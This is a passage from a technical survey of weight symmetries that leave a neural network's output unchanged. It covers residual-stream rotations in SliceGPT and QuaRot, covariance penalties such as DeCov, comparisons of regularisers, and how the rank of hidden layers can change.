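The gate weights cannot be rescaled this way. SiLU of 1 is 0.73 and SiLU of 2 is 1.76, more than twice as much, so doubling the gate weights does not double the activity. Reordering the neurons preserves the output if all three sets of weights are reordered together. Bento and Seabra give two reasons why rotations do not preserve it: SiLU acts on each neuron separately, and the product of two rotated vectors is not the rotated product. Rotating the activity in this layer therefore requires an extra step in the network, which made the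 feed-forward block of a 7-billion-parameter model 3.2% to 5.1% slower in Bento and Seabra's measurements.

### The residual stream

Every attention and feed-forward block takes its input from one running vector per token, called the residual stream, and adds its output to the same vector. Godfrey and colleagues note that a matrix used to change this vector at one layer must also be applied at every other layer joined by these additions, since otherwise the network would add a changed vector to an unchanged one.

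Before a block uses the stream, a normalisation step rescales it. In Llama and many other recent models this step is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each component by a learned number, its gain. Leave the gains aside for a moment. A rotation $Q$ keeps the length of every vector, so

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Qx) = Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x).$$

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity to prove that one can rotate the whole stream. The rotation multiplies the input embeddings, and the output weights and biases of every block, by $Q$. It also replaces each block's input weights $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top}$ and changes the final readout in the same way. The stream then starts as $Qx$. Normalisation preserves the factor $Q$, and the input weights cancel it because $W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top}Q = W_{\text{in}}$.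 The block therefore computes exactly what it did before, except that its output $y$ becomes $Qy$, and the new stream is $Qx + Qy = Q(x+y)$. The same argument applies to every later block, and the readout removes the last $Q$. The rotation changes only the stream and leaves the activity of the queries, keys, values and feed-forward neurons as it was.

Other invertible maps generally change the lengths of different vectors by different factors, and after RMSNorm no fixed matrix can undo the effect. One exception is multiplying the whole stream by the same positive number, which the normalisation divides out.

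The gains complicate matters. With gains of 1 and 3, a rotation by 45° would require the matrix

$$Q\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}Q^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

in their place, and a list of gains has no room for the off-diagonal entries. The remedy is to fold the gains into the next weights: multiply each column of $W_{\text{in}}$ by the corresponding gain and set the gain to 1. This doesn't change the output, and afterwards every rotation is available.

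If the gains stay where they are, the only permitted rotations are signed permutations, which reorder the components and flip the signs of any of them. Sweeney (2026) proves this in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, assuming that no two components have equal gains in every normalisation step. Sweeney found no pair that breaks this assumption in five public models. The network's function still determines the stream only up to a rotation, because the same architecture also allows gains of 1. Only signed permutations keep each component recognisable, which matters when moving a list of component numbers from one model to another.

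Older transformers use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the vector's components before dividing by their standard deviation. The subtraction removes the part of the vector along the all-ones direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$. Rotating the vector before the subtraction gives the same result as rotating it afterward only if the rotation maps that direction to itself or its opposite. So even with the gains folded in, the other directions can rotate freely only among themselves. With the gains in place, the only changes permitted under Sweeney's result are reorderings and a single sign flip applied to all components together.

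Ashkboos and colleagues avoid the restriction by moving LayerNorm's mean subtraction into the output weights of the preceding block. The stream then always averages zero across its components, so RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm and any rotation is permitted. This conversion removes a direction the network never used, so it can lower the stream's rank by one without changing the output.

Sweeney also tested the permitted changes numerically. In seven models, random reorderings, with sign flips where the theory allows them, changed the output scores by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Independent sign flips in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed the scores by as much as 105.8.

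### Rotating the stream to compress a model

SliceGPT uses this freedom to make models smaller. It runs sample text through the network and finds the directions in which the stream is largest. It then rotates the stream so that each component corresponds to one of these directions, which makes the average product of any two different components over the sample zero. Because these directions differ from block to block, it uses a separate rotation for each block and inserts an extra matrix on the path between them.

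The output is unchanged up to this point. It changes when SliceGPT then deletes the smallest components, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, deleting 25% raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, from 3.32 to 4.60.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses rotation to remove outliers. In large language models, a few components of the stream take values far larger than the rest. This makes it hard to store activity in 4 bits, because the rounding step has to be coarse enough for the largest value. QuaRot maps the largest magnitude in each vector to 7. If one component is 70 and the others are near 1, the step is 10 and all the others round to zero.

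QuaRot rotates the residual stream with a randomised Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. In a stream of 4,096 components each entry is ±1/64, so an outlier of 70 contributes only about 1.1 to each new component. The paper plots the input to a feed-forward block in the tenth layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 before and after the rotation. The outliers appear only in the first plot, yet at full precision the two networks give the same output. The function a network computes therefore doesn't determine whether its neurons have outliers.

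Two networks with equal exact outputs can still behave very differently after rounding. With 4-bit weights and activity and the simplest rounding rule, the rotated model had a perplexity of 8.37, against 5.47 for the original at full precision. SmoothQuant, an earlier method that rescales components without mixing them, had a perplexity of 83.12 with the same rounding rule. The gap between the two methods is large, but they also differ in other details, so it doesn't measure the effect of rotation alone.

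### Recent uses of these symmetries

Most of the individual symmetries were known by 2024. In 2026, researchers worked out which of them survive in current architectures and tested what happens to tools that ignore them. Sweeney reordered and sign-flipped the residual stream of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then moved a LoRA adapter that classifies the sentiment of film reviews to the altered model. With both the order and the signs corrected, accuracy was 0.944, compared with 0.945 originally. With only the order corrected, it was 0.523, no better than the model without the adapter. Kim applies the same kind of test to gradients, whose sizes can change along with the weights.

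Bento and Seabra choose the rotation during training. They add a penalty on large components that updates only the rotation, while the usual training objective updates the ordinary weights. In a model with half a billion parameters, perplexity with 4-bit weights was 16.76, compared with 27.69 after the same training without the penalty. At full precision both versions had a perplexity of 9.56, as expected if the rotation doesn't change the network's outputs. The test used a single passage of 2,048 tokens, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

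Even where the network allows any invertible matrix, as it does for attention values, there is a reason to single out rotations. A rotation leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, so the usual penalty on that sum does not favor one rotation over another.

The table below lists the changes that each component permits regardless of its weights. Individual networks may permit more, as the ReLU examples show.

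| Component | Permitted changes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Any invertible affine map | The next weights and biases can undo it |
| ReLU or leaky ReLU layer | Positive scaling of each neuron; reordering | $\varphi(ax) = a\,\varphi(x)$ for positive $a$ |
| Tanh layer | Sign flips; reordering | $\tanh(-x) = -\tanh(x)$ |
| Sigmoid layer | Replacing $h$ with $1-h$; reordering | Negating the input turns $h$ into $1-h$, and the next bias absorbs the shift |
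| Queries and keys | Any invertible matrix per head | Only their inner product matters |
| Queries and keys with rotary encoding | Rotation and scaling within each pair of components | The change must commute with turns that depend on position |
| Values and output weights | Any invertible matrix per head | Averaging over positions treats all components alike |
| SwiGLU block | Nonzero scaling of the up weights, undone in the down weights; reordering | Activity is proportional to the up factor but not to the gate's input |
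| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains folded in | Any rotation; one common positive factor | Rotations keep lengths, and normalisation removes a common factor |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains in place | Reordering and sign flips; one common positive factor | Other rotations would need a full matrix in place of the gains |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm, gains folded in | Rotations that keep or reverse the all-ones direction; one common positive factor | LayerNorm subtracts the average of the components |
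| Residual stream with LayerNorm, gains in place | Reordering and one sign flip for all components; one common positive factor | Flipping some signs but not others would alter the average |

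## Covariance and correlation, and whether penalising them helps

The maps a layer permits determine how far its covariances and correlations can change while the output stays the same. In a linear layer, both can change almost arbitrarily. In a ReLU layer, the covariances can change but the correlations cannot, except in special cases. Networks trained with a penalty on covariance still often do better on test data, which needs a separate explanation.

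### The effect of a linear map on covariance

The rule $\tilde C = QCQ^{\top}$, stated earlier for linear layers, follows from the definition of covariance. When a change of weights turns every $h$ into $\tilde h = Q(h-m)$, the mean becomes $\tilde\mu = Q(\mu-m)$, so the deviation from the mean is

$$\tilde h - \tilde\mu = Q(h-\mu),$$

and the shift $m$ has gone. The covariance matrix is the average of $(h-\mu)(h-\mu)^{\top}$ over the inputs. Since $Q$ is the same for every input, it can move outside the average:

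$$\tilde C = \operatorname{average}\!\left[Q(h-\mu)(h-\mu)^{\top}Q^{\top}\right] = QCQ^{\top}.$$

To find a $Q$ that gives a linear layer some other covariance matrix $C'$ of the same rank $r$, write both matrices in terms of their eigenvectors (perpendicular directions along which the activity is uncorrelated) and eigenvalues (the variances along those directions):

$$C = U\Lambda U^{\top}, \qquad C' = V\Lambda' V^{\top}.$$

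The columns of $U$ and $V$ are the eigenvectors. The diagonal matrices $\Lambda$ and $\Lambda'$ each hold $r$ positive eigenvalues followed by zeros. Let $S$ be the diagonal matrix with entries $\sqrt{\Lambda'_{kk}/\Lambda_{kk}}$ in the first $r$ places and 1 in the others, and take $Q = VSU^{\top}$. All three factors are invertible, so $Q$ is too, and

$$QCQ^{\top} = VSU^{\top}\,U\Lambda U^{\top}\,USV^{\top} = V(S\Lambda S)V^{\top} = V\Lambda'V^{\top} = C'.$$

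This $Q$ turns the layer's directions of variation to match the target's and scales each one to the required variance. Scaling cannot make a zero variance positive, so the ranks must be equal.

The earlier network outputs $2a+b$ from two linear neurons, where $a$ and $b$ are independent with variance 1. If the neurons compute $a$ and $-0.9a+0.436b$, they have a correlation of −0.9 and each has variance 1. The readout $(4.065,\ 2.294)$ then restores the output.

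Removing all correlation between neurons still leaves many possible bases for the layer. If the layer's covariance matrix is the identity, a rotation $R$ changes it to $RIR^{\top} = I$, so the neurons stay uncorrelated with equal variance. A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 independent rotation angles, and whitening does not determine any of them.

### Scaling and rotation

If $Q$ multiplies each neuron $i$ by its own positive number $d_i$, the formula gives $\tilde C_{ij} = d_i d_j C_{ij}$. The standard deviations become $d_i\sigma_i$, so

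$$\tilde\rho_{ij} = \frac{d_i d_j\, C_{ij}}{d_i\sigma_i\, d_j\sigma_j} = \rho_{ij}.$$

The network's function therefore does not determine a ReLU layer's covariances, but it does determine the layer's correlations, up to a relabelling of the neurons and apart from the exceptions already described.

A rotation has the opposite effect on the eigenvalues. If $v$ is an eigenvector of $C$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then

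$$\tilde C(Qv) = QCQ^{\top}Qv = QCv = \lambda\, Qv,$$

because $Q^{\top}Q = I$. The eigenvalues stay the same, and so does their sum, the layer's total variance. The covariances and correlations can change a great deal. Rotating two uncorrelated neurons with variances 4 and 1 by 45° gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}2.5&-1.5\\-1.5&2.5\end{pmatrix},$$

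a correlation of −0.6. The eigenvalues are 4 and 1 in both cases. Running the example backwards shows that a rotation can also remove correlation, and this works for any layer: rotate so that each neuron lies along an eigenvector of $C$. SliceGPT uses nearly the same rotation on a transformer's residual stream.

| Change to the layer | Covariances | Correlations | Eigenvalues of $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
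| Reordering | Same, relabelled | Same, relabelled | Same |
| Per-neuron scaling | Multiplied by $d_i d_j$ | Same | Usually change |
| Rotation | Usually change | Usually change | Same |
| Any invertible linear map | Can match any matrix of the same rank | Usually change | Usually change, but the number above zero stays the same |

### Altering the correlations of a trained classifier

Besides the random scaling already reported, Choi and colleagues applied two maps that mix neurons to the fifth layer of their six-layer digit classifier. Because of the ReLU, the next layer's weights cannot exactly undo these two maps.

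| Map applied to the layer | Test error | Average activity | Covariance | Correlation | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.54% | 6.79 | 4.29 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Random positive scaling | 2.54% | 3.37 | 1.04 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Ones, with a random diagonal | 2.76% | 158.88 | 723.55 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Whitening | 5.48% | 1.22 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The third map is a matrix of ones, except on the diagonal, where the entries are random numbers between 0 and 1. Each new neuron receives nearly the sum of all the old weighted sums, so the neurons become near copies of one another. Choi and colleagues generated 100 of these matrices and kept one that combined high correlation with comparable error. They also fine-tuned the weights into the output layer after applying the maps. The result shows that a digit classifier can have an average correlation of 0.80 and still make few mistakes, but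 not how a typical matrix of this kind would perform.

The sparsity column suggests how the network adapted. After the change, almost no neurons output zero, so the ReLU cut off almost nothing and the layer was nearly linear. A refitted readout on such a layer can classify digits well, but the resulting network computes a different function from the original.

For the whitening map, Choi and colleagues calculated $Q$ and $m$ as if the ReLU were absent, and the correlation fell to 0.09 instead of zero. They call the error "slightly worse", though it is more than double the original error. We can't attribute this increase to the low correlation, because the ReLU also cut off activity that the original network had used.

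### DeCov, a penalty on covariance

DeCov, the method of Cogswell and colleagues, adds a penalty to the training loss. On each batch of inputs it computes

$$L_{\text{DeCov}} = \frac12\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2,$$

the sum of the squared covariances between different neurons. It leaves out the variances, because nothing is wrong with a neuron whose activity varies widely. The slope of the penalty with respect to neuron $a$'s activity on example $m$ is proportional to

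$$\sum_{j\neq a} C_{aj}\,(h_j^m - \mu_j).$$

A training step therefore lowers neuron $a$'s activation on examples where the neurons that vary with it are above their means, and raises it where they are below them.

The penalty depends on the scale of the activity. Halving all the activity of a linear or ReLU layer and doubling the outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs the same, but cuts the covariances to a quarter and the penalty to a sixteenth. Cogswell and colleagues point out that setting all the incoming weights to zero would minimise the penalty.

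In practice, DeCov seems to reduce covariance mostly by shrinking activity. Choi and colleagues trained a digit classifier with and without DeCov. Average activity was 0.50 with it and 4.93 without it, while covariance was 0.01 with it and 2.08 without it. Dividing all activity by ten would by itself reduce the covariance to about 0.02. Correlation differed much less, at 0.19 with DeCov and 0.27 without it.

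DeCov often improved accuracy, whatever its effect on the layer. Cogswell and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. The ImageNet figures below are for an architecture called Network in Network.

| Accuracy on unseen images | Neither | Dropout | DeCov | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
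| CIFAR-10 | 75.24% | 77.45% | 79.72% | 79.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.52% | 43.55% | 40.34% | 45.10% |
| ImageNet | 58.67% | 58.95% | 58.85% | 59.08% |

The gain is large on CIFAR-10 and tiny on ImageNet, but the gap between training and validation accuracy shrank on both, from 13.01 to 9.48 points on ImageNet. A penalty on squared weights gave almost no gain on CIFAR-10 (75.29%), so DeCov's gain there did not come simply from keeping the weights small. When networks already trained with dropout were trained further with DeCov, their accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly.

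Another of their experiments was designed so that decorrelation should help. Each image showed two digits side by side. In the training images, a left digit from 0 to 4 always appeared with a right digit from 5 to 9, while in the test images the two digits were unrelated. A network that has learned to use one digit as a clue to the other will do worse on the test images. DeCov raised test accuracy on the left digit from 97.94% to 98.74%, and on the right digit, where the training data were more misleading, from 96.75% to 97.99%. Dropout gave smaller gains on both. The training images alone do not determine how the network should treat the missing combinations, and the penalty apparently led training to a solution that handled them better.

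### Twelve regularisers compared

A regulariser is any addition to training meant to improve performance on unseen data. Choi and colleagues compared eleven regularisers with training without one. They tested two penalties on weights, dropout, batch normalisation (which standardises each neuron over a batch), and seven penalties on hidden activity, including DeCov and penalties on total activity and on stable rank (one of the rank estimates). They chose the strength of each penalty using separate validation data and averaged results over five training runs. They applied the regularisers to the fifth layer of the digit classifier, and the statistics below come from that layer.

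| Regulariser | Test error | Average activity | Covariance | Correlation | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85% | 4.93 | 2.08 | 0.27 | 2.41 |
| Dropout | 2.70% | 2.72 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 2.75 |
| DeCov | 2.50% | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 7.12 |
| Penalty on total activity | 2.35% | 1.29 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 5.94 |
| Penalty on stable rank | 2.81% | 7.23 | 226.2 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The penalty on stable rank lowered the estimate to 1.00, as intended, so nearly all of the layer's activity lay along one direction. The neurons became almost copies of each other, but the error was about the same as without a regulariser. The difference between 2.81% and 2.85% is well within the variation between runs.

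The network with the penalty on total activity had the lowest error in the table, though its neurons were more correlated than the baseline's. Across all twelve networks, error had practically no correlation (−0.03) with the average correlation between neurons. Without the two networks with rank penalties, the figure is −0.30, so the more correlated networks did slightly better, if anything. Twelve networks on an easy task can't establish a trend, but these results don't support the idea that lower correlation means better generalisation.

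The comparison also covered 19 settings across handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which differed in the amount of training data, the width of the layer, the optimiser and the number of classes. No regulariser was best in every setting, and four of them had the lowest error in at least one of the seven CIFAR-10 settings. The penalty on total activity was best in the standard setting for all three datasets, but in a digit classifier with only eight neurons per hidden layer it raised the error from 10.52% to 88.65%, which is no better than guessing.

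DeCov had a lower average error than no regulariser in 10 of the 19 settings. Its average error was higher in all six settings with 1,000 or 5,000 training images, though often by less than the variation between runs. This is surprising because DeCov is meant to reduce overfitting, which is usually worst when data are scarce.

Choi and colleagues recommend treating regularisers as a set of tools and trying them all. On CIFAR-10, the best of the twelve beat the baseline by 1.86 to 6.01 percentage points, depending on the setting. The best one was chosen by its test error, which somewhat inflates these gains.

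### Why dropout lowers covariance and raises correlation

Cogswell and colleagues found that dropout lowers covariance. Choi and colleagues also found that covariance fell with dropout, from 2.08 to 0.87, but correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.42. The two changes are compatible because average activity also fell, from 4.93 to 2.72. That shrinkage alone would have lowered covariance to about 0.63, but it fell only to 0.87 because the neurons had become more strongly correlated.

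This correlation, however, includes only positive activity, and leaving out the zeros can reverse its sign. Suppose two ReLU neurons produce $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$, $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$ on four inputs. Their correlation is 1 on the two inputs where both are active, but −0.8 over all four. Dropout also raised sparsity in the digit classifier from 0.34 to 0.58, so the zeros matter more there. The measurements show that active neurons became more alike, but not how the correlation over all inputs changed.

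Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, offer a reason to care about what correlated neurons share. They studied a small "student" network that learns from noisy labels produced by a fixed "teacher" network. In their simplest case the teacher has one hidden neuron, with weight vector $w^*$, and the student has two, whose weight vectors split into a useful part and a leftover part:

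$$w_i = R_i w^* + \tilde w_i, \qquad \tilde w_i \perp w^*.$$

The inputs are independent, with equal variance, so the correlation between the weighted sums of the two student neurons is the cosine of the angle between $w_1$ and $w_2$. It separates into

$$\rho = \underbrace{\cos\theta_1\cos\theta_2}_{\text{shared signal}} + \underbrace{\frac{\tilde w_1\cdot\tilde w_2}{\|w_1\|\,\|w_2\|}}_{\text{shared noise}},$$

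where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $w_i$ and $w^*$. Noise that the two neurons share adds up in the output, whereas independent noise partly cancels. In a run that kept each neuron with probability 0.68 at every step, dropout lowered the shared noise and improved generalisation, even though it also left the neurons less well aligned with the teacher. When the labels contained no noise, hardly any dropout was best.

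In this model, dropout lowers the correlation of the weighted sums. This does not contradict a rise in correlation among active ReLU neurons, which is a different quantity in a different network. The split also suggests why average correlation predicts error so poorly, since the average combines harmless and harmful agreement.

### How a penalty can help

The CIFAR-10 result for DeCov fits Choi and colleagues' argument very well, although at first it looks like a problem for it. The hidden layer that Cogswell and colleagues penalised there had 64 neurons and no activation function, so any invertible affine map can be applied to it and undone in the next layer. They could have whitened that layer in their unpenalised network, which would have removed all the covariances and left the test accuracy at 75.24%.

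So low covariance itself cannot explain the 79.72% that they got by training with the penalty. Training with the penalty found a different function, since the training accuracy was 88.78% with it and 100% without it.

The covariance penalty also did not rule out the function that the unpenalised network had learned. The whitened version of that network fits every training image and has no covariance between its neurons over the training set. Covariances within a single batch would still fluctuate a little, but shrinking the layer's activity can make the penalty on them arbitrarily small. The covariance penalty did change the route that training took. It may also have increased the squared-weight penalty on the old function, because a shrunken layer needs large outgoing weights.

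Nguyen-Lam, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Continual Few-Shot Learning*, make the same point about an image classifier that learns new classes from a few examples. Rotating its final projection does not affect the classification loss, so a rotation can bring the correlation penalty of any lowest-loss solution to zero without changing that loss. They still use the penalty, to stop the vectors for different objects in an image from becoming redundant. However, they argue that requiring every component to keep a minimum variance does conflict with classification, because good classifiers tend to draw all images of a class together.

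A function-preserving change can speed up training without a penalty term. *Natural Neural Networks* (Desjardins, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015) presents a training method based on such a change. At regular intervals, the method measures the mean and covariance of each hidden layer and places a whitening matrix $U$ between that layer and the next weights $W$. It replaces $W$ with $V = WU^{-1}$, so that $VU = W$ and the network still computes the same function. Ordinary gradient descent then updates $V$ and leaves $U$ fixed until the next measurement.

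Each whitening leaves the network's function exactly the same but changes the next gradient step, and the benefit comes from these steps. Gradient descent learns faster along some directions of correlated activity than along others. Desjardins and colleagues measured this unevenness with the condition number of the Fisher matrix, which describes how strongly the network's predictions respond to small changes in its weights. Whitening reduced the condition number by more than 95% in a small digit classifier. On a deep network that compresses and reconstructs digits, the method reached a lower training error than standard methods, whether compared by number of updates or by computing time.

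Later methods keep layer inputs decorrelated throughout training. *Correlations Are Ruining Your Gradient Descent* (2024) and *Efficient Deep Learning with Decorrelated Backpropagation* (2024) both multiply each layer's input by a decorrelating matrix and update that matrix alongside the ordinary weights.

A network that trains faster can still generalise worse. In *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) proved that a network whose first layer is fully connected can generalise only by using the information in the table of inner products between samples, and that whitening the data removes some of this information. If there are no more samples than input features, whitening can make every pair of samples equally far apart, so the table no longer shows which ones are similar. In their experiments, whitening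 also harmed generalisation in several architectures. They whitened the network's input data, so the result doesn't directly apply to a penalty on a hidden layer, but it does show that removing correlation isn't guaranteed to help.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent results for ordinary classifiers suggest that these penalties help mainly by making optimisation easier. In *Weak-SIGReg*, Akbar (2026) penalised the distance between a layer's covariance matrix and the identity matrix, using a random projection to 64 dimensions to save memory. All the networks in the table learned to classify CIFAR-100.

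| Network | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer whose training had collapsed | 20.73% | 72.02% |
| The same type of transformer after careful manual tuning | 70.76% | 71.65% |
| ResNet-18, without data augmentation | 79.03% | 79.42% |
| ResNet-18, with data augmentation | 82.13% | 82.13% |

The penalty fixed a network that was failing to train but barely helped the ResNets, which already trained well. If uncorrelated neurons were valuable in themselves, one would expect the ResNets to improve too. Their batch normalisation and residual connections already stabilise training. This small study by one researcher reports no variation between runs, so only the improvement in the failing network is clearly larger than chance.

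Covariance penalties matter more in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from unlabelled images. The network is commonly trained to produce similar vectors for two crops of the same image. A network that gives every image the same vector meets this goal perfectly but is useless. DeCov would not prevent this, because constant neurons have no covariance. Requiring the covariance matrix to be the identity does prevent it, because every component must then vary. This requirement excludes functions whose final vectors have lost rank. When the last layer is linear, it excludes no others, because changing that layer's weights can whiten any full-rank output.

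The case that *LeJEPA* makes for equal variance in all directions depends on how later users of the vectors fit a readout. If the readout has a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on its squared coefficients, fitting shrinks its coefficient along a direction of variance $v$ by the factor

$$\frac{v}{v+\lambda}.$$

For $\lambda = 0.1$ and two directions with variances 1.9 and 0.1, the factors are 0.95 and 0.5. If both variances are 1, which keeps the total the same, both factors are 0.91. Equal variances therefore help a lot if the task depends on the second direction, and hurt slightly if it depends on the first.

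The case is weaker without a penalty on the readout. *LeJEPA* proves that unequal variances then increase the total noise in the fitted coefficients. But an unpenalised linear readout makes exactly the same predictions after any invertible linear map of the vectors, because the fitted coefficients adjust to compensate for the map. The extra noise in the coefficients therefore doesn't make the predictions noisier.

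The method may also not produce the distribution it aims for. Its penalty, SIGReg, projects a batch of vectors onto random lines and compares each projection with a bell curve. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* shows that in batches of 256 vectors with 64 components, vectors confined to 48 dimensions can get a better score than real samples from the target distribution. Networks trained with SIGReg had a participation ratio, another rank estimate, far below the number of components throughout training. This means their variance was unequal, so their good accuracy is not evidence that equal variance helps.

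The same paper replaces SIGReg with separate penalties on the lengths and the directions of the vectors. This raised accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet from 78.92% to 81.00%. With a further term that made length and direction independent, as the full target distribution requires, accuracy rose only to 79.98%. Both versions target nearly uncorrelated components. The paper proves that if the lengths and directions match their targets, every eigenvalue of the matrix of average products between components lies within $2/\sqrt d$ of 1, or 0.125 for the 256 components used here. Enforcing spread-out directions more effectively may well have helped, but the last percentage point came from letting length depend on direction, which a covariance matrix barely reflects.

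Too strong a penalty can improve the statistic but damage the network. *Learning to Be Different* (2026) trained robot controllers that combine the predictions of several components, and penalised correlation between the components' outputs. With twelve components and a suitable penalty, a rank estimate of their outputs rose from 0.47 to more than 0.83 of its maximum. With the strongest penalty, the measures of diversity kept improving, but for four of the five numbers of components tested, the robots succeeded less often than with controllers trained without a penalty.

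## When rank stays fixed and when it can change

Rank stays fixed under more changes than covariance and correlation do. An invertible affine map can give a linear layer almost any correlations, but it cannot change the layer's rank, which is the number of independent directions in which its activity varies. A network's function still does not determine the rank of its hidden layers, because some changes that preserve the function are not invertible maps of a layer's activity.

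### Why invertible maps keep the rank

Multiplying a matrix by another matrix never raises its rank. When $\tilde h = Q(h-m)$, the covariance matrix becomes $\tilde C = QCQ^{\top}$, so

$$\operatorname{rank}(\tilde C) = \operatorname{rank}(QCQ^{\top}) \le \operatorname{rank}(C),$$
$$\operatorname{rank}(C) = \operatorname{rank}(Q^{-1}\tilde C\,Q^{-\top}) \le \operatorname{rank}(\tilde C).$$

An invertible affine map of the activations leaves their covariance rank unchanged, because neither the map nor its inverse can increase it. Rotation, per-neuron scaling, reordering and the sigmoid's switch from $h$ to $1-h$ are all invertible affine maps, so none of them changes the rank.

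### One output, two ranks

Suppose a network with two linear hidden neurons outputs $2a$, where the inputs $a$ and $b$ are again independent with variance 1. If the first neuron's activation is $a$ and the readout is $(2,0)$, the second neuron's activation can be either $b$ or always 0. The rank is 2 with $b$ and 1 with 0, though the network has the same width and the same output for every input in both cases.

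| Hidden neurons | Readout | Output | Rank | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $0$ | $(2,0)$ | $2a$ | 1 | Undefined |
| $a$ and $a$ | $(1,1)$ | $2a$ | 1 | 1 |
| $a$ and $b$ | $(2,0)$ | $2a$ | 2 | 0 |
| $a+b$ and $a-b$ | $(1,1)$ | $2a$ | 2 | 0 |

An invertible map leads from the first row to the second, and another from the third to the fourth. No invertible map leads between the rank-1 and rank-2 rows. Replacing $(a,b)$ with $(a,0)$ discards $b$. No map of the layer's activity can turn $(a,0)$ into $(a,b)$, because $(a,0)$ contains no information about $b$. The second neuron has to get $b$ from the input, through new incoming weights.

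Moving from the second row to the last adds $b$ to one neuron and subtracts it from the other, which raises the rank from 1 to 2 and lowers the correlation from 1 to 0. In the last row, the next layer adds the two neurons' activations, so $b$ cancels. In general, a change $n$ in the activation vector has no effect on a next layer with weights $W_2$ if $W_2n = 0$. A linear layer can therefore carry extra activity in such directions without affecting the output.

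### Neurons that contribute nothing

With an activation function, the simplest way to add such activity is to add a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) calls a network with one hidden layer reducible if it has such a neuron, or if two of its neurons have the same incoming weights. In either case, a network with one fewer neuron computes the same function. Reversing the reduction widens a network without changing the function it computes.

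A new neuron with no outgoing weight raises the rank by one, unless its activity is a weighted sum of the other neurons' activity plus a constant. The small ReLU layer from the first section has three neurons, four inputs and rank 2. A fourth neuron that activates only on input A would raise the rank to 3, the maximum for four inputs.

Unused neurons are sometimes harder to spot. Şimşek and colleagues also describe "zero-type" groups, whose neurons share incoming weights and have outgoing weights that sum to zero. Two such neurons might have outgoing weights of 5 and −5. Removing both would leave the output unchanged, although removing only one would change it. The pair adds two to the width but at most one to the rank.

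*Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2023) extends the list to networks with biases and to the common activation functions. Its additions include the constant neuron, which has zero incoming weights and gives the same value for every input. The next layer's biases can absorb that value. A constant neuron widens the layer without raising the rank, since its activity never varies.

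They wanted to recover the weights of a "teacher" network from its inputs and outputs. They trained several larger "student" networks to imitate it, kept the neurons that recurred across students, and discarded the redundant ones. This recovered the weights of shallow and deep teachers with less than 10% extra neurons per layer. Redundant neurons therefore occur in trained networks, at least when the network is wider than its task requires.

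Engineers also add parts that initially have no effect on the output, so that they can enlarge a trained model without losing what it has learned. In *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, Lok (2026) expanded a transformer from 12 to 48 layers by adding 36 copied blocks. In one version, the new blocks' output weights started at zero, and in another, each new block's output was multiplied by zero. In both versions, the largest difference in the model's output scores at the moment of growth was 0.00, even though the neurons inside the new blocks were active.

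### Duplicated neurons

Copying a neuron and giving each copy half of the original outgoing weights also preserves the output. The network that computes $2a+b$ from the neurons $a$ and $a+b$ can instead have the neurons $a$, $a$ and $a+b$, with readout $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,1)$. Its covariance matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first two rows are equal, so the rank is still 2. The two copies have a correlation of 1, and the average correlation over all pairs rises from 0.71 to 0.80. Copying a neuron works with any activation function, so even a ReLU layer's average correlation is fixed only for a given width.

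The outgoing weights do not have to be split evenly between the two copies of a neuron. In *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) give an example where the copies get 0.9 and 0.1 of the original weights. In a ReLU layer, one can instead halve the incoming weights of both copies and keep the outgoing weights unchanged. Each copy then has half the original activity, and the next layer adds the halves. For linear layers, they describe a more general expansion in which a tall matrix $M$ turns the layer's activity $h$ into a longer vector $Mh$, and the next layer undoes this with a matrix $M^{+}$ that satisfies $M^{+}M = I$. The new neurons can be mixtures of the old ones, but the rank stays the same because the old activity can be recovered from the new.

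If copied neurons have equal incoming and outgoing weights when training continues, gradient descent gives them equal updates, so they remain copies and the extra width adds nothing to the rank. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) describes the usual remedy of adding a little noise to the new weights so that the copies can become different. With this noise, the network's output only approximately matches the original output.

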